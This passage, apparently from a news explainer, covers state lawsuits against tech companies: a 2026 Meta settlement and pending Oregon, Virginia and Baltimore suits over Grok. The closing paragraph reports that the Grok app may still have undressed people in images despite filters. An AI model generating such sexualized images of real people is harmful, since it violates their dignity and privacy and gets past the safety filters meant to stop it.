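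Such cases can settle for large sums before a court rules. In 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by Virginia, 47 other states and several territories, including a claim that it had intentionally misled the public about the safety of its platforms. Virginia's Attorney General announced that the state would receive at least $353 million and that Meta would have to add safety features for children.

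The Oregon and Virginia cases were less than two weeks old in early December, so the companies had probably not formally answered them yet. It is unclear how far Baltimore's case has progressed. The companies will probably ask the judges to dismiss the state suits, which rely heavily on news reports. If the suits survive, the states can demand internal records, which could show how many requests Grok refused, when each filter took effect, and whether anyone at X knew on 14 January that the app would still undress people.
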